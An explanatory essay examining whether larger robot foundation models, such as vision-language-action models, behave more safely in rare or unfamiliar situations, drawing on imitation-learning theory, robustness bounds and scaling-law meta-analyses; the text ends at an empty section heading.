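# Does a larger model make a robot safer in extreme situations? The evidence on robot foundation models

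## What is being scaled, and what would count as safer

A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data that can plan or control many robot tasks. Earlier robot software usually did one job, such as climbing stairs. A robot foundation model takes images from the robot's cameras and an instruction in everyday language, and its output is used to move the robot. In *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, the 2026 white paper that launched the Physical AI Safety Institute (PAISI), Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking report that companies have raised more than $18.7 billion to build such models.

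Language models became more capable as developers made them larger, and many robotics groups hope the same will happen with robot models. Whether a larger model also makes a robot safer in conditions unlike anything in its training is a separate question. The answer depends on what is being made larger and what counts as safe.

### From camera image to motor command

Most of the evidence concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map images and an instruction directly to motor commands. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind project, introduced the name. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a later model that is a convenient example because its weights and code are public.

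OpenVLA's vision encoder takes a camera image of 224 by 224 pixels and turns each small patch into a list of numbers. A second, much smaller network converts these lists into the format a language model uses for incoming words. The language model, Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, processes the patches and the instruction together and produces seven tokens (the units of text in a language model). Three stand for a change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens. Ordinary software translates the tokens into distances and angles, the arm moves, and the next image comes in. This cycle runs about six times a second on one consumer graphics card.

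The translation works because OpenVLA's developers divided each dimension into 256 equal bins and assigned each bin a rarely used token in the language model's vocabulary. The bins span the 1st to the 99th percentile of the movements in the training data. If that range were −2 cm to +2 cm for sideways motion, each bin would be about 0.16 mm wide, and a 5 cm jerk in a single step would have no token. Other VLAs avoid bins. *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the model π0 has a separate "action expert" attached to its language model, which generates continuous movements by flow matching, a method that starts from random noise and shifts it towards a plausible action. Many VLAs also output a "chunk", a short run of future actions from one observation, so the arm keeps moving for a moment before the model processes a new image.

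Almost none of this starts from scratch. Developers take a pretrained vision-language model, one that can already answer questions about pictures because it has learned from web data, and adapt it by behaviour cloning. They collect recorded demonstrations, usually from people who steer the robot remotely, and adjust the parameters until the model reproduces the recorded actions. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write the quantity to minimise as

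$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $l$ for the instruction, $o_{\le t}$ for everything observed up to step $t$, $a_t$ for the action the demonstrator took, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability that the model gives to that action. The average runs over all demonstrations. OpenVLA's training used 970,000 of them and went through the set 27 times, where language models usually make one or two passes. The formula has no term for damage or injury. A model learns to keep clear of a hand only so far as the demonstrators did, and where no demonstrator ever faced a situation, the formula does not constrain the model's behaviour there directly.

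A planner is a language model that chooses the sequence of actions and leaves their execution to another controller. In SayCan, the system behind *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), a language model breaks a request into short skills and separately trained policies carry them out. A planner can therefore choose a dangerous step that the controller executes perfectly, or a sensible step that the controller executes badly. Current systems often combine a planner with a VLA. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) pairs an orchestrator, which makes and revises the plan, with a VLA that turns each instruction into movement, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists a family of such "embodied reasoning" models.

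The distinction between planners and VLAs is also becoming less clear. PAISI's founders wrote in mid-2026 that developers do not let language models control robots directly, because the results are poor. By November, *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had described a general reasoning model of 27 billion parameters trained to look at camera images, reason in text and write down the gripper's next pose, which standard software converts into joint angles. The model completed 60% of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot, a type absent from its training. It learned without demonstrations, by trial and error in simulation, with a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, so this method too gives no direct weight to harm.

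### Size, data and computation

Model size means the number of trained parameters, not the amount of data or computation used to train them. Developers can train a 7-billion-parameter network on a thousand demonstrations or a million, and go through the data once or 27 times. OpenVLA's final training run used 64 processors for two weeks.

Published comparisons seldom isolate the effect of size. The smaller OpenVLA beat RT-2-X, a VLA with 55 billion parameters, by 16.5 percentage points across 29 tasks. But OpenVLA also had more varied robot data and a different vision encoder, and its developers credit those changes for the improvement. The result shows that such changes can outweigh a large difference in size, but not how well RT-2-X would have performed with the same changes. Tang and colleagues' comparison of their own model with π0.5, a smaller VLA and successor to π0, has the opposite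 bias because the larger model also had a different training method.

This happens partly because a research group that wants its new robot to work better changes everything that might help. A larger network also needs more computation for the same data, so at least those two quantities tend to rise together. Outsiders often cannot hold data constant either. OpenVLA, for example, uses vision encoders and a language model whose weights were released without details of the training data. Scaling-law studies try to separate the effects of model size, data and computation by fitting power laws to performance as one of them grows.

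Data may well be the largest confounder. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded the research group Convergent Robotics in 2026, point out in their launch essay that π0.5 can work in kitchens it has never been in. They argue that its web-pretrained backbone alone does not explain this, because 97.6% of the examples in its training mixture are recordings from different robots, web images and hand-written subtask labels.

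### What makes a situation extreme

An extreme situation is a rare condition, far from the training data, in which a wrong action can cause serious harm. A bumped camera may produce images unlike any in training, but this isn't an extreme situation if the robot is in an empty room where little can go wrong. A hot stove is dangerous, but it may not qualify either, because it may appear in thousands of demonstrations. Researchers call test conditions in-distribution when they resemble the training data and out-of-distribution when they do not, regardless of how dangerous the conditions are.

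Three kinds of change tend to get mixed up under the word "robustness":

- Ordinary variation is what any home or workshop produces in a week. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, test seven forms of it: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background textures and sensor noise.
- Rare hazards are events such as a pan catching fire or a child reaching into the workspace. Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. The same instruction can be safe or dangerous depending on who is in the room.
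- Deliberate attack means that a person tampers with the robot's inputs or its training data to cause misbehaviour. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, review more than 500 papers, a large share of them on attacks and defences. An attacker looks for the weak spot however rare it is, so a robot that copes with poor lighting may still be easy to sabotage.

Most experiments test ordinary variation because, as Alt and colleagues note, many unsafe scenarios cannot ethically be staged with real people, and nobody has yet found a way to generate realistic simulated ones in large numbers. Researchers therefore often have to rely on tests of small changes, such as a moved camera, to judge how a robot would handle an emergency, such as a burning pan. A model that fails under a small change is unlikely to cope with a drastic one, but success under a small change is only weak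 evidence that it would cope.

### Success, retention and harm

Suppose that model A completes 90% of its tasks under familiar conditions and 45% after the conditions change, while an otherwise unrelated model B goes from 60% to 36%. Retention is success under changed conditions divided by success under the original ones, so it is 50% for A and 60% for B. A still does the job more often. B loses a smaller share of what it could do before. Someone who has to pick a robot for the changed workplace would take A, and someone who wants to know which model depends less on familiar conditions would look at B. (Effective robustness, a related measure, is performance out of distribution above what in-distribution performance would predict.)

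A buyer who compares real models only by their standard scores can end up choosing the one that does worse once conditions change. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) tested nine public VLAs on a set of simulated tasks and then on altered versions of those tasks. π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, fell from 90.6% to 25.7%, a retention of 28%. The original π0 started far lower, at 71.9%, but fell only to 42.9%, a retention of 60%.

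None of these percentages measures harm. In the 55 out of 100 runs that model A fails, the robot may freeze, or it may knock a pot of boiling water off the stove. A robot can also cause harm by completing its task, for example if it is told to hand a knife to a toddler. Harm avoidance therefore has to be measured separately. For planners, one such measure is the safety intention score, the share of plans that avoid danger whether or not a robot could carry them out.

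Task success still has some bearing on safety. Li, Yin and colleagues treat robustness to changed conditions as a safety matter because, they argue, errors compound over a long movement, so one early misperception can spoil every later step. PAISI's founders worry instead about robots that do very well in evaluations and then cause harm that nobody tested for. Research papers typically report success rates of around 80 to 90%, and the founders expect developers to fix the visible failures that remain because nobody would buy the product otherwise. On their view, a rising success rate is not reassuring by itself, and it may put robots into more homes before anyone has measured the rare failures.

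### LIBERO

Many results on robustness rest on a single simulated benchmark, *LIBERO*. It has 130 tabletop and kitchen tasks, such as opening a drawer and putting a bowl in it, with 50 human demonstrations for each. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. VLA researchers now use it as a general test of skill. They usually take 40 of the tasks, fine-tune a model on the demonstrations and run each task 50 times from fixed starting states, for a total of 2,000 runs.

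LIBERO scores measure only whether the robot completes the task. The simulator checks a list of conditions at the end of each run, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, so a robot that knocks over everything else on the way still succeeds if the bowl ends up there.

LIBERO scores also no longer separate good models, since several now score around 97%. Grachev and colleagues tested how much of that performance requires learned control. They stored about 137,000 moments from the demonstrations. At each step, their program looked up the 13 stored moments most similar to the current one and blended the actions that had followed them. This lookup, with no policy training, completed 91.7% of runs. Under altered conditions it still completed 82.4%, outperforming seven of the nine VLAs. π0.5 did better on both counts (97.7% and 85.5%), so learned models can add something, but a system can score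 high on LIBERO by doing little more than copying. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes the same point, that success from the standard starting states is a poor guide to behaviour once the scene changes.

### Two expectations

Some researchers expect larger models to carry more general knowledge into new scenes. Brohan and colleagues found in 2023 that RT-2 could act on concepts absent from its robot data, and that its 55-billion-parameter version generalised better than its 5-billion-parameter version. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a planner and a VLA that both inherit the world knowledge of Google's Gemini models. *StarVLA-α* (2026) attributes its good results under changed lighting, backgrounds and layouts to a strong pretrained backbone. Tang and colleagues report that their model scores 74.4% on standard LIBERO, well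 below π0.5, but succeeds in 57.4% of runs when given a new task in a familiar scene, against 0.75% for π0.5. They suspect that step-by-step reasoning explains the difference.

The opposing expectation is that models fit the training conditions ever better without improving in rare ones. Fei and colleagues argued in 2025 that VLAs overfit to narrow cues. When they changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to keep reaching for the soup. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes scores above 90% largely to "rote memorization". In 2026, Grachev and colleagues found that the actions of the eight VLAs they could compare were closer to some training demonstration than a new human demonstration was. Copying is a good strategy on LIBERO's standard tasks, so this does not prove that the models can only copy. Alt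 and colleagues apply the argument to safety, which they think requires training on large numbers of rare edge cases. Li, Zheng and colleagues go further with their "capability–risk duality", the claim that each added capability creates new ways to fail.

Hardly any of these authors makes a claim about parameter count alone. The optimists mostly credit pretraining and reasoning, while the sceptics mostly blame the demonstrations. Their findings are partly compatible, because Brohan and colleagues themselves reported that web knowledge gave RT-2 no new motions beyond the skills in its robot data. A larger model might therefore recognise a burning pan that a smaller one would miss, but still have no practised movement for dealing with it. Recognition may not be enough even when the movement is easy. Alt and colleagues cite models that identify a risk in the abstract but fail to act safely in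 a concrete scene. In such cases, extra knowledge helps only to the extent that training connects it to what the arm does.

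## Theory: which errors more parameters can and cannot remove

A robot's overall error rate is an average over the conditions it meets. If $p$ is the share of conditions that are unlike the training data, then

$$e_{\text{total}} = (1-p)\,e_{\text{familiar}} + p\,e_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

Suppose that 1% of conditions are unfamiliar and that the robot fails in half of them. (The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.) With an error rate of 5% in familiar conditions, the total is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 50%, or 5.45%. Now let larger models cut the familiar error tenfold, and then tenfold again:

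| Error in familiar conditions | Total error | Share of all errors that happen in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.45% | 9% |
| 0.5% | about 1.0% | 50% |
| 0.05% | about 0.55% | 91% |

The first tenfold improvement removes about four fifths of all errors, and the next removes less than half of what remains. No improvement in familiar conditions can bring the total below 0.5%. If a failure in unfamiliar conditions does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary one, for example, because it involves boiling water rather than a misplaced bowl, expected damage falls by only about 9% from the top row to the bottom.

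The equation holds for any robot, but the floor assumes that the unfamiliar error stays at 50% as models grow. That error would fall wherever pretrained knowledge lets a larger model recognise a hazard, such as the burning pan, and training has linked that recognition to a practised movement, such as backing away. If it fell to 20%, the floor would drop to 0.2%. The unfamiliar error could also rise with size if a larger model fits the quirks of its training scenes more closely.

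The share $p$ can also change, because people may well send a robot that makes few visible mistakes into more varied homes. If $p$ doubles to 2%, the total in the bottom row rises to about 1.05%, slightly worse than the middle row, so the second tenfold improvement no longer lowers the total.

### How small errors add up over a task

Covariate shift occurs when a model's inputs change but the right response to each input stays the same. A robot's own movements can cause this shift. If an arm reaches for a cup and stops 1 cm too far to the left, its camera image differs slightly from those in the demonstrations, because the demonstrators rarely missed. The arm's next movement is then less reliable, and the image after that may differ even more from the demonstrations.

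Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on how bad this can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the expert's in a state that the expert would visit. A task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the robot somewhere that no demonstration covers, and every step from then on costs 1. A mistake at step one therefore costs $T$, a mistake at step two costs $T-1$, and so on. Each of these has a probability of at most about $\epsilon$, so the expected extra cost is at most about $\epsilon(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1)$, or roughly $\epsilon T^2/2$. Their bound has the same form:

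$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the expert's.

OpenVLA acts about six times a second, so a 50-second task takes about 300 steps. With one mistake in 10,000 steps, isolated mistakes would add up to an expected cost of 0.03, whereas the worst-case bound is 9. The extra cost is lower than the bound in many real tasks, but in some problems it does grow with the square of the task's length.

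A larger model can help by lowering $\epsilon$. Halving $\epsilon$ halves the bound, but doubling the length of the task quadruples it, so a robot needs a quarter of the error rate to keep the same guarantee on tasks twice as long. The floor of 0.5% can also fall, because compounding errors cause some of the unfamiliar conditions the robot meets. A model that strays less often meets fewer of them, so $p$ falls along with the familiar error. But greater accuracy on ordinary steps doesn't make a faulty stove any less likely to set a pan on fire.

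*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how interactive correction changes the bound. In its method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the learned policy takes control, an expert supplies the right action for each state the policy reaches, and the policy trains again on the old and new data together. After several rounds, the training data include the states that the policy's own mistakes lead to. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in those states, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

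This $\epsilon$ is harder to make small than the earlier one, since it covers the states that the policy reaches as well as those an expert would. The safety of the result depends mainly on $u$. If an expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task is, and the cost grows only in proportion to $T$. But if the arm has knocked a pot of boiling water onto someone, no later action undoes it. In such cases $u$ can be as large as $T$, and as Ross and colleagues point out, the advantage over plain behaviour cloning disappears. The linear bound is therefore most useful for mistakes that were recoverable anyway. (They tested DAgger on two video games and on character recognition; whether corrections help today's robot models is an experimental question.)

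### Must long tasks be worse?

The quadratic bound has often served as an argument that behaviour cloning is unsuited to long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of the penalty comes from how the older analysis measured error. They studied the logarithmic loss, which is also the standard loss for VLAs that output actions as tokens. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learned policy's expected shortfall in reward is at most

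$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward in one run, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of different policies that the learner can choose from. The number of steps doesn't appear. When a run simply counts as a success or a failure, $R$ is 1, and a task of 300 steps needs no more demonstrations than one of 30.

The proof is based on how often a run contains any deviation from the expert, and it treats each such run as losing the full reward $R$, no matter when the deviation occurs. The logarithmic loss keeps such runs rare regardless of length, in effect because a longer demonstration also contains more steps to learn from. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the gap to the expert did not grow with the length of the task.

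The guarantee requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and that it uses the same parameters at every step, as a VLA does. If the expert's actions vary, as human demonstrators' do, and there is a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. The guarantee also covers only runs in the environment where the demonstrations took place, so it does not apply if the kitchen changes.

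A larger network is more likely to contain the expert's policy, but it also raises $|\Pi|$, which weakens the guarantee. OpenVLA, for example, has 7 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the logarithm of the number of possible settings is about 78 billion. With 970,000 demonstrations, the formula then limits the shortfall to about 640,000, although the shortfall can never exceed 1. Trained networks evidently behave as if they were far less complex than this crude count implies, so the result is no reason to expect large models to fail. But the theorem also gives no reason to expect a larger model to be more reliable when the set of demonstrations is fixed.

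### Continuous movements

A learner can reasonably aim to match an expert exactly when the actions are words or button presses. But a robot's next movement is a list of real numbers, and predicting 2.001 cm where the expert moved 2.000 cm counts as a disagreement. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this difference between discrete and continuous actions matters a great deal. A learner can get very close to a smooth expert everywhere and still almost never match it exactly, so the guarantee of Foster, Block and Misra does not carry over.

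They then construct control problems that look easy. The expert is smooth and predictable, and if something nudges the system, the effect of the nudge dies away exponentially fast. Even so, there are problems of this kind for which any simple learned policy has an error in use of at least

$$C\,\min\{1.05^H \epsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, and $\epsilon_n$ reflects the error a good learner can reach on the expert's own states with $n$ demonstrations. $C$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how abruptly the learned policy may change. "Simple" means the policy is smooth and acts only on the current state, and any random noise it adds is of the same kind in every state. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps and more than 2 million after 300, so on a long task the error soon reaches the cap set by the second term.

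Two robot arms that respond differently to the same command illustrate the idea behind the proof. Each arm has an expert whose small corrections keep it steady, but the corrections for one arm would make the other swing further and further. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which arm it has. Sending no commands would be safe on both arms but would imitate either expert poorly. Any simple policy that imitates well therefore risks destabilising one of the arms. A network with more parameters has the same problem because it learns from the same demonstrations.

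Many real robot models can partly avoid this result because they aren't simple in this sense. In a simulation of their difficult system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that the error of plain behaviour cloning grew quickly. A diffusion policy, which like π0 turns random noise into an action, did better, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight helped further. Still, random commands or no commands at all eventually beat every learned policy on this system. OpenVLA's 256 bins make exact agreement possible again, but they introduce a rounding error, which can also compound.

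Some systems are unstable on their own, such as a humanoid that falls over when its controller stops. For these systems, the same paper proves that in the worst case no method that learns only from demonstrations avoids exponential growth in error, whatever form the policy takes. But it also finds that plain behaviour cloning keeps the error under control if the demonstrations spread widely enough over nearby states, for instance because the expert often has to recover from small disturbances.

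Generative policies also have limits that come from their form. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, a 2026 preprint, proves that policies which turn random noise into actions through a continuous function cannot cover several separate ways of doing a task without sometimes producing an invalid action. For example, an arm might be able to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. As the noise varies gradually from values that lead left to values that lead right, the output has to pass through the middle, where the obstacle is. A larger network can narrow the range of bad noise values by switching more sharply, but the range doesn't vanish as long as the function is continuous.

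### When the demonstrations fit more than one policy

All of these bounds apply to a learner that tries to copy a known expert. Often, though, the demonstrations don't determine which rule the expert was following. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, and it is perhaps the clearest case in which the data lack the information a larger model would need to do better.

A robot arm might learn to pass tools across a workbench from recordings in which the demonstrator stops the arm for five seconds whenever a colleague reaches in. If the colleague wears orange gloves in every recording, "stop for a hand" and "stop for anything orange" give the same action in every image. Both rules therefore have the same training loss and the same score on held-out recordings from the same workshop. The difference shows up only when someone reaches in with bare hands while the arm is moving,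 and an arm following the orange rule would not stop.

The same arm can illustrate causal confusion, in which a policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause. Suppose the arm has a lamp, in the camera's view, that lights up when the arm brakes. At six images a second, each five-second stop yields about 30 images. The lamp is off in the first and on in the other 29. A policy that keeps still whenever the lamp is on will match the demonstrator in 29 of the 30 images without using the hand. When the policy controls the arm, it never stops, because the lamp lights up only after the arm has braked.

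Model size could matter in the lamp case. The one remaining image contains a hand and no lit lamp, so a model with enough capacity to learn from it can reach a lower loss by learning to stop for hands, though it could also memorise some other detail of the image. In the glove case, no image distinguishes a rule about hands from one about colour, so the rule the network learns depends on its architecture, its training procedure and what it learned beforehand. Pretraining might help, because many web photographs show bare hands, and a network that already represents "hand" may find the hand rule easier to learn than the colour rule. But minimising the loss does not guarantee this, and adding a few recordings with bare hands would be more dependable than adding another billion parameters.

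The robots that kept reaching for the alphabet soup in Fei and colleagues' tests may be a real example, if the familiar scene was enough to predict the right movement during training without the instruction.

### Why a smooth fit needs many parameters

The best-known theoretical argument in favour of size concerns small changes to the input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, start from an old rule of thumb, that fitting $n$ data points takes about $n$ parameters. They prove that fitting the points smoothly takes about $n \times d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the input. Smoothness here means a small Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in the output per unit of change in the input. For a model $f$ with $N$ parameters that fits noisy data more closely than the noise level, the law says that, up to logarithmic factors,

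$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\gamma$ is how far the training error lies below it. With a million data points in 1,000 dimensions, and leaving the factor $\gamma/\sigma$ aside, a model with a million parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 32. Somewhere, then, a tiny change in the image produces a change in the output 32 times as large. With a billion parameters the lower limit falls to about 1.

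A counting argument explains why. In high dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere (the "isoperimetry" of the title). A given function with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore has only a tiny chance, around $e^{-nd/L^2}$, of matching $n$ labels that contain random noise. A model with $N$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{N}$ distinct functions. For at least one of them to fit, $N$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which gives the law's bound, $L \gtrsim \sqrt{nd/N}$.

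The theorem assumes that the labels are noisy, that the parameters are not extremely large, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry or are a mixture of groups that do. *The Price of Robustness*, a 2026 paper on the same question for classifiers, explains that without the last condition, the chance of a lucky fit would not shrink fast enough for the theorem to cover moderately smooth functions. The trade-off between smoothness and size also depends on how smoothness is measured. Bubeck and Sellke mention that two-layer networks face no such trade-off under another measure, the Barron norm.

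"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" also compares its law with experiments on image recognition, in a discussion it describes as highly speculative. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and kept rising up to 3 million. The paper estimates that 1 to 10 million are needed, which fits these results better than the classical rule does. For ImageNet, with 14 million photographs, it estimates 10 to 100 billion parameters, but the networks that researchers had trained for robustness had at most about 1 billion. If this reading is right, robust image models did not exist because nobody had built one large enough.

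For robots, though, the law covers only a narrow part of what could go wrong, namely the worst possible change of a given small size, such as faint noise that an attacker adds to the camera image. Moving the camera alters nearly every pixel, and a burning pan takes the image even further from the original, so even a very smooth model may produce quite a different action. Smoothness also isn't always desirable, because a child at the edge of the frame may change only a few hundred pixels but completely change the right action.

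Even for small changes, the law implies only that a small model can't fit the data both closely and smoothly, not that training a large model will find a smooth solution among all those that fit. A large model isn't always necessary either, because the law doesn't apply if developers stop training once the error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke describe the link between their quantities (training error and worst-case smoothness) and robust performance on new data as an open problem.

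It is hard to tell whether a given VLA is large enough. OpenVLA's input image contains about 150,000 numbers. If its effective dimension is a hundredth of that, in line with the guess for ImageNet, then smoothly fitting the roughly 137,000 moments in the LIBERO demonstrations would take about 200 million parameters. OpenVLA has more than 30 times as many. But its main training run used 970,000 demonstrations, and counting only five images from each raises the requirement above 7 billion.

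OpenVLA is not robust to small changes in its input images. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (Tai, 2026) cites an attack that altered each colour value by at most 16 of 255 levels, too little for a person to notice. The attack reduced OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO from 95% to under 5%. The law of robustness is compatible with two explanations: the model is too small for its data, or nothing in its training favoured a smooth solution.

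### A claimed trade-off between capability and robustness

Tai's own contribution is a theorem which, he argues, makes some such weakness unavoidable, because any VLA has to trade capability against robustness within a fixed budget. The inequality is

$$I(A^*;A) + \big[I(A;\tilde{A}) - I(A;\delta)\big] \le H(A^*) + I(X;\tilde{X})$$

$A^*$ is the expert's action, $A$ the model's action and $\tilde{A}$ the model's action under attack. $X$ and $\tilde{X}$ are the clean and the attacked input, and $\delta$ is the change the attacker makes. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $H$ is entropy, the amount of information in the expert's action. The first term on the left is Tai's measure of capability, and the bracket is his measure of robustness.

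The inequality is correct under Tai's assumptions, but it does not establish a trade-off. The proof shows separately that capability is at most $H(A^*)$ and robustness is at most $I(X;\tilde{X})$, then adds the two limits. Similarly, a student who can score at most 100 in maths and at most 100 in history can score at most 200 in total, but a good maths mark doesn't lower the history mark. Tai gives an example of a policy that reaches both limits at once, when the noise is independent of the image and the right action is to reproduce the input. A trade-off may still exist for other reasons, and Tai cites earlier proofs of one for certain classifiers.

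Current models are also very far below these limits. For OpenVLA under a weak attack, the right-hand side is about 5,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while the left-hand side is between 4 and 11 nats across all of Tai's main tests. A tighter version for OpenVLA's vision encoder lowers the right-hand side to between 86 and 142 nats under a somewhat stronger attack, and capability takes up 5 to 9% of that. Tai reports no violations in 308 test settings, but this is weak support for a trade-off because the inequality follows from the definitions, and only an estimation error could have violated it.

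Another problem with his measure of robustness, mutual information, is that it is high whenever the attacked action is predictable from the clean one, even if the attacked action is wrong. If a fixed pattern on the camera image made the arm move in exactly the opposite direction every time, the policy would score as perfectly robust. In his measurements, the robustness term stays between about 1.2 and 1.3 nats on average while the permitted attack grows eightfold. The budget also depends only on properties of the task and the attack, so a developer could not use even a tight version of the inequality to decide whether to build a larger model.

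## What scaling-law studies measure

For model size, the power law that scaling-law studies fit to a model's error usually has the form

$$\text{error}(N) = a\,N^{-\beta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $a$ depends on the task, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the error falls. Multiplying $N$ by ten multiplies the error by the same factor, whatever the model's starting size. Papers usually report the exponent with its minus sign.

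With an exponent of −0.331, a model with ten times the parameters has about 47% of the error, because $10^{-0.331}$ is about 0.47. A robot that fails in 20% of its attempts would fail in about 9% after a tenfold increase in size, 4% after a hundredfold increase and 2% after a thousandfold increase. Each step adds ten times as many parameters as the one before and removes fewer failures. Cutting the error to a thousandth, from 20% to 0.02%, would take $1000^{1/0.331}$, or about a billion, times as many parameters. For a model of OpenVLA's size, that would be about 8 billion billion parameters.

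### Pooling the robot experiments

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, derived the exponent of −0.331 from a meta-analysis of 327 papers on robot foundation models and on language models used in robotics. Only 13% of the papers included any kind of scaling experiment. Sartor and Thompson found 43 sets of results that each covered at least three model sizes, fitted a curve to each set, and compared the exponents.

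They fitted the error rate, which is 100 minus the success rate in per cent, with the formula

$$\text{ErrorRate}(N) = \left(\frac{B}{N}\right)^{\beta} + E$$

where $B$ is a constant and $E$ is an offset. The "47% left" applies only to the part of the error above $E$. In one of the fits $E$ is about 45, so on that curve even an infinitely large model would still fail in 45% of its attempts. In 21 of the 34 fits that Sartor and Thompson analysed, $E$ is negative, so a large enough model would have a failure rate below zero. Such a curve may describe the measured points well, but it cannot hold far beyond them.

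The mean exponent also depends on which fits are included. Sartor and Thompson restricted their analysis to exponents between −1 and 0, which excludes any case where larger models did worse. Of the 43 sets, 34 remained, with a mean exponent of −0.246. The figure of −0.331 is the mean of the 23 fits with an R² (the share of the variation in the error that the curve explains) above 0.7. This filter makes larger models look better, because when size makes little difference, a curve based on size explains little of the variation. Eight of the 11 fits it removed had exponents between 0 and −0.05.

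| Fits included | Number of fits | Mean exponent (95% interval) | Error left after tenfold growth | Growth needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 34 | −0.246 (−0.337 to −0.155) | 57% | 17 times |
| All models, R² above 0.7 | 23 | −0.331 (−0.449 to −0.212) | 47% | 8 times |
| VLAs | 23 | −0.238 (−0.358 to −0.119) | 58% | 18 times |
| VLAs, R² above 0.7 | 13 | −0.368 (−0.552 to −0.184) | 43% | 7 times |

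The last two columns apply the mean exponent to the error above the offset. A few steep curves also increase the size of the mean exponents. The median of all 34 exponents is −0.172, and Sartor and Thompson calculate from it that halving the error takes about 56 times as many parameters.

Even the intervals in the table are probably too narrow. Eighteen of the 34 fits come from a single paper, on a 2023 system called VIMA, so they are not independent evidence. A high R² does not necessarily mean that the curve is right, because a curve with three adjustable constants can often pass almost exactly through three points. The largest model in a typical experiment was also only about ten times the size of the smallest. The billionfold figure therefore illustrates how slowly such a curve falls and is not a forecast.

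Only three fits cover language models in robotics, which include planners. Their mean exponent is −0.073, with an interval that includes zero. Sartor and Thompson also conclude that robot performance improves faster with scale than language performance does, but the two are hard to compare. The robot exponents describe the share of failed tasks, while the exponents for language performance, which are closer to zero at roughly −0.07 to −0.1 for size, describe the loss on predicting the next word.

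### Seen and unseen tasks

Sartor and Thompson separated tasks that a model had seen in training from tasks that it had not. The exponent was further from zero for seen tasks (−0.270 against −0.195), as it would be if size helped mainly with familiar tasks. However, each figure is the mean of only two fits, and the 95% intervals, −3.6 to 3.1 for seen tasks and −2.5 to 2.1 for unseen tasks, include both large improvements and large harms. The comparison therefore doesn't establish any effect of size.

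There are enough fits for the amount of data to compare seen and unseen tasks. The mean exponent is −0.389 for seen tasks (15 fits) and −0.155 for unseen ones (27 fits), and the intervals don't overlap. With these exponents, ten times as many demonstrations would leave about 41% of the error on seen tasks but 70% on unseen ones. The gap narrows when only fits with a high R² are included, and different papers contribute to the two groups, so some of it may come from differences between the experiments. Still, the gap suggests that improvements measured on familiar tasks are likely to overstate improvements on new ones. Sartor and Thompson add that robotics papers often test on conditions that overlap with the training set.

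The variety of the extra data may matter more than the number of demonstrations, according to Sartor and Thompson's summary of *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues. The study's exponents for the number of different objects and environments range from −0.446 to −0.844. Read in the same way as the others, these mean that ten times as many environments or objects would leave between 14% and 36% of the error. Lin and colleagues studied policies for single tasks, so the figures may not apply to a general-purpose model.

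### When a model is too small for its data

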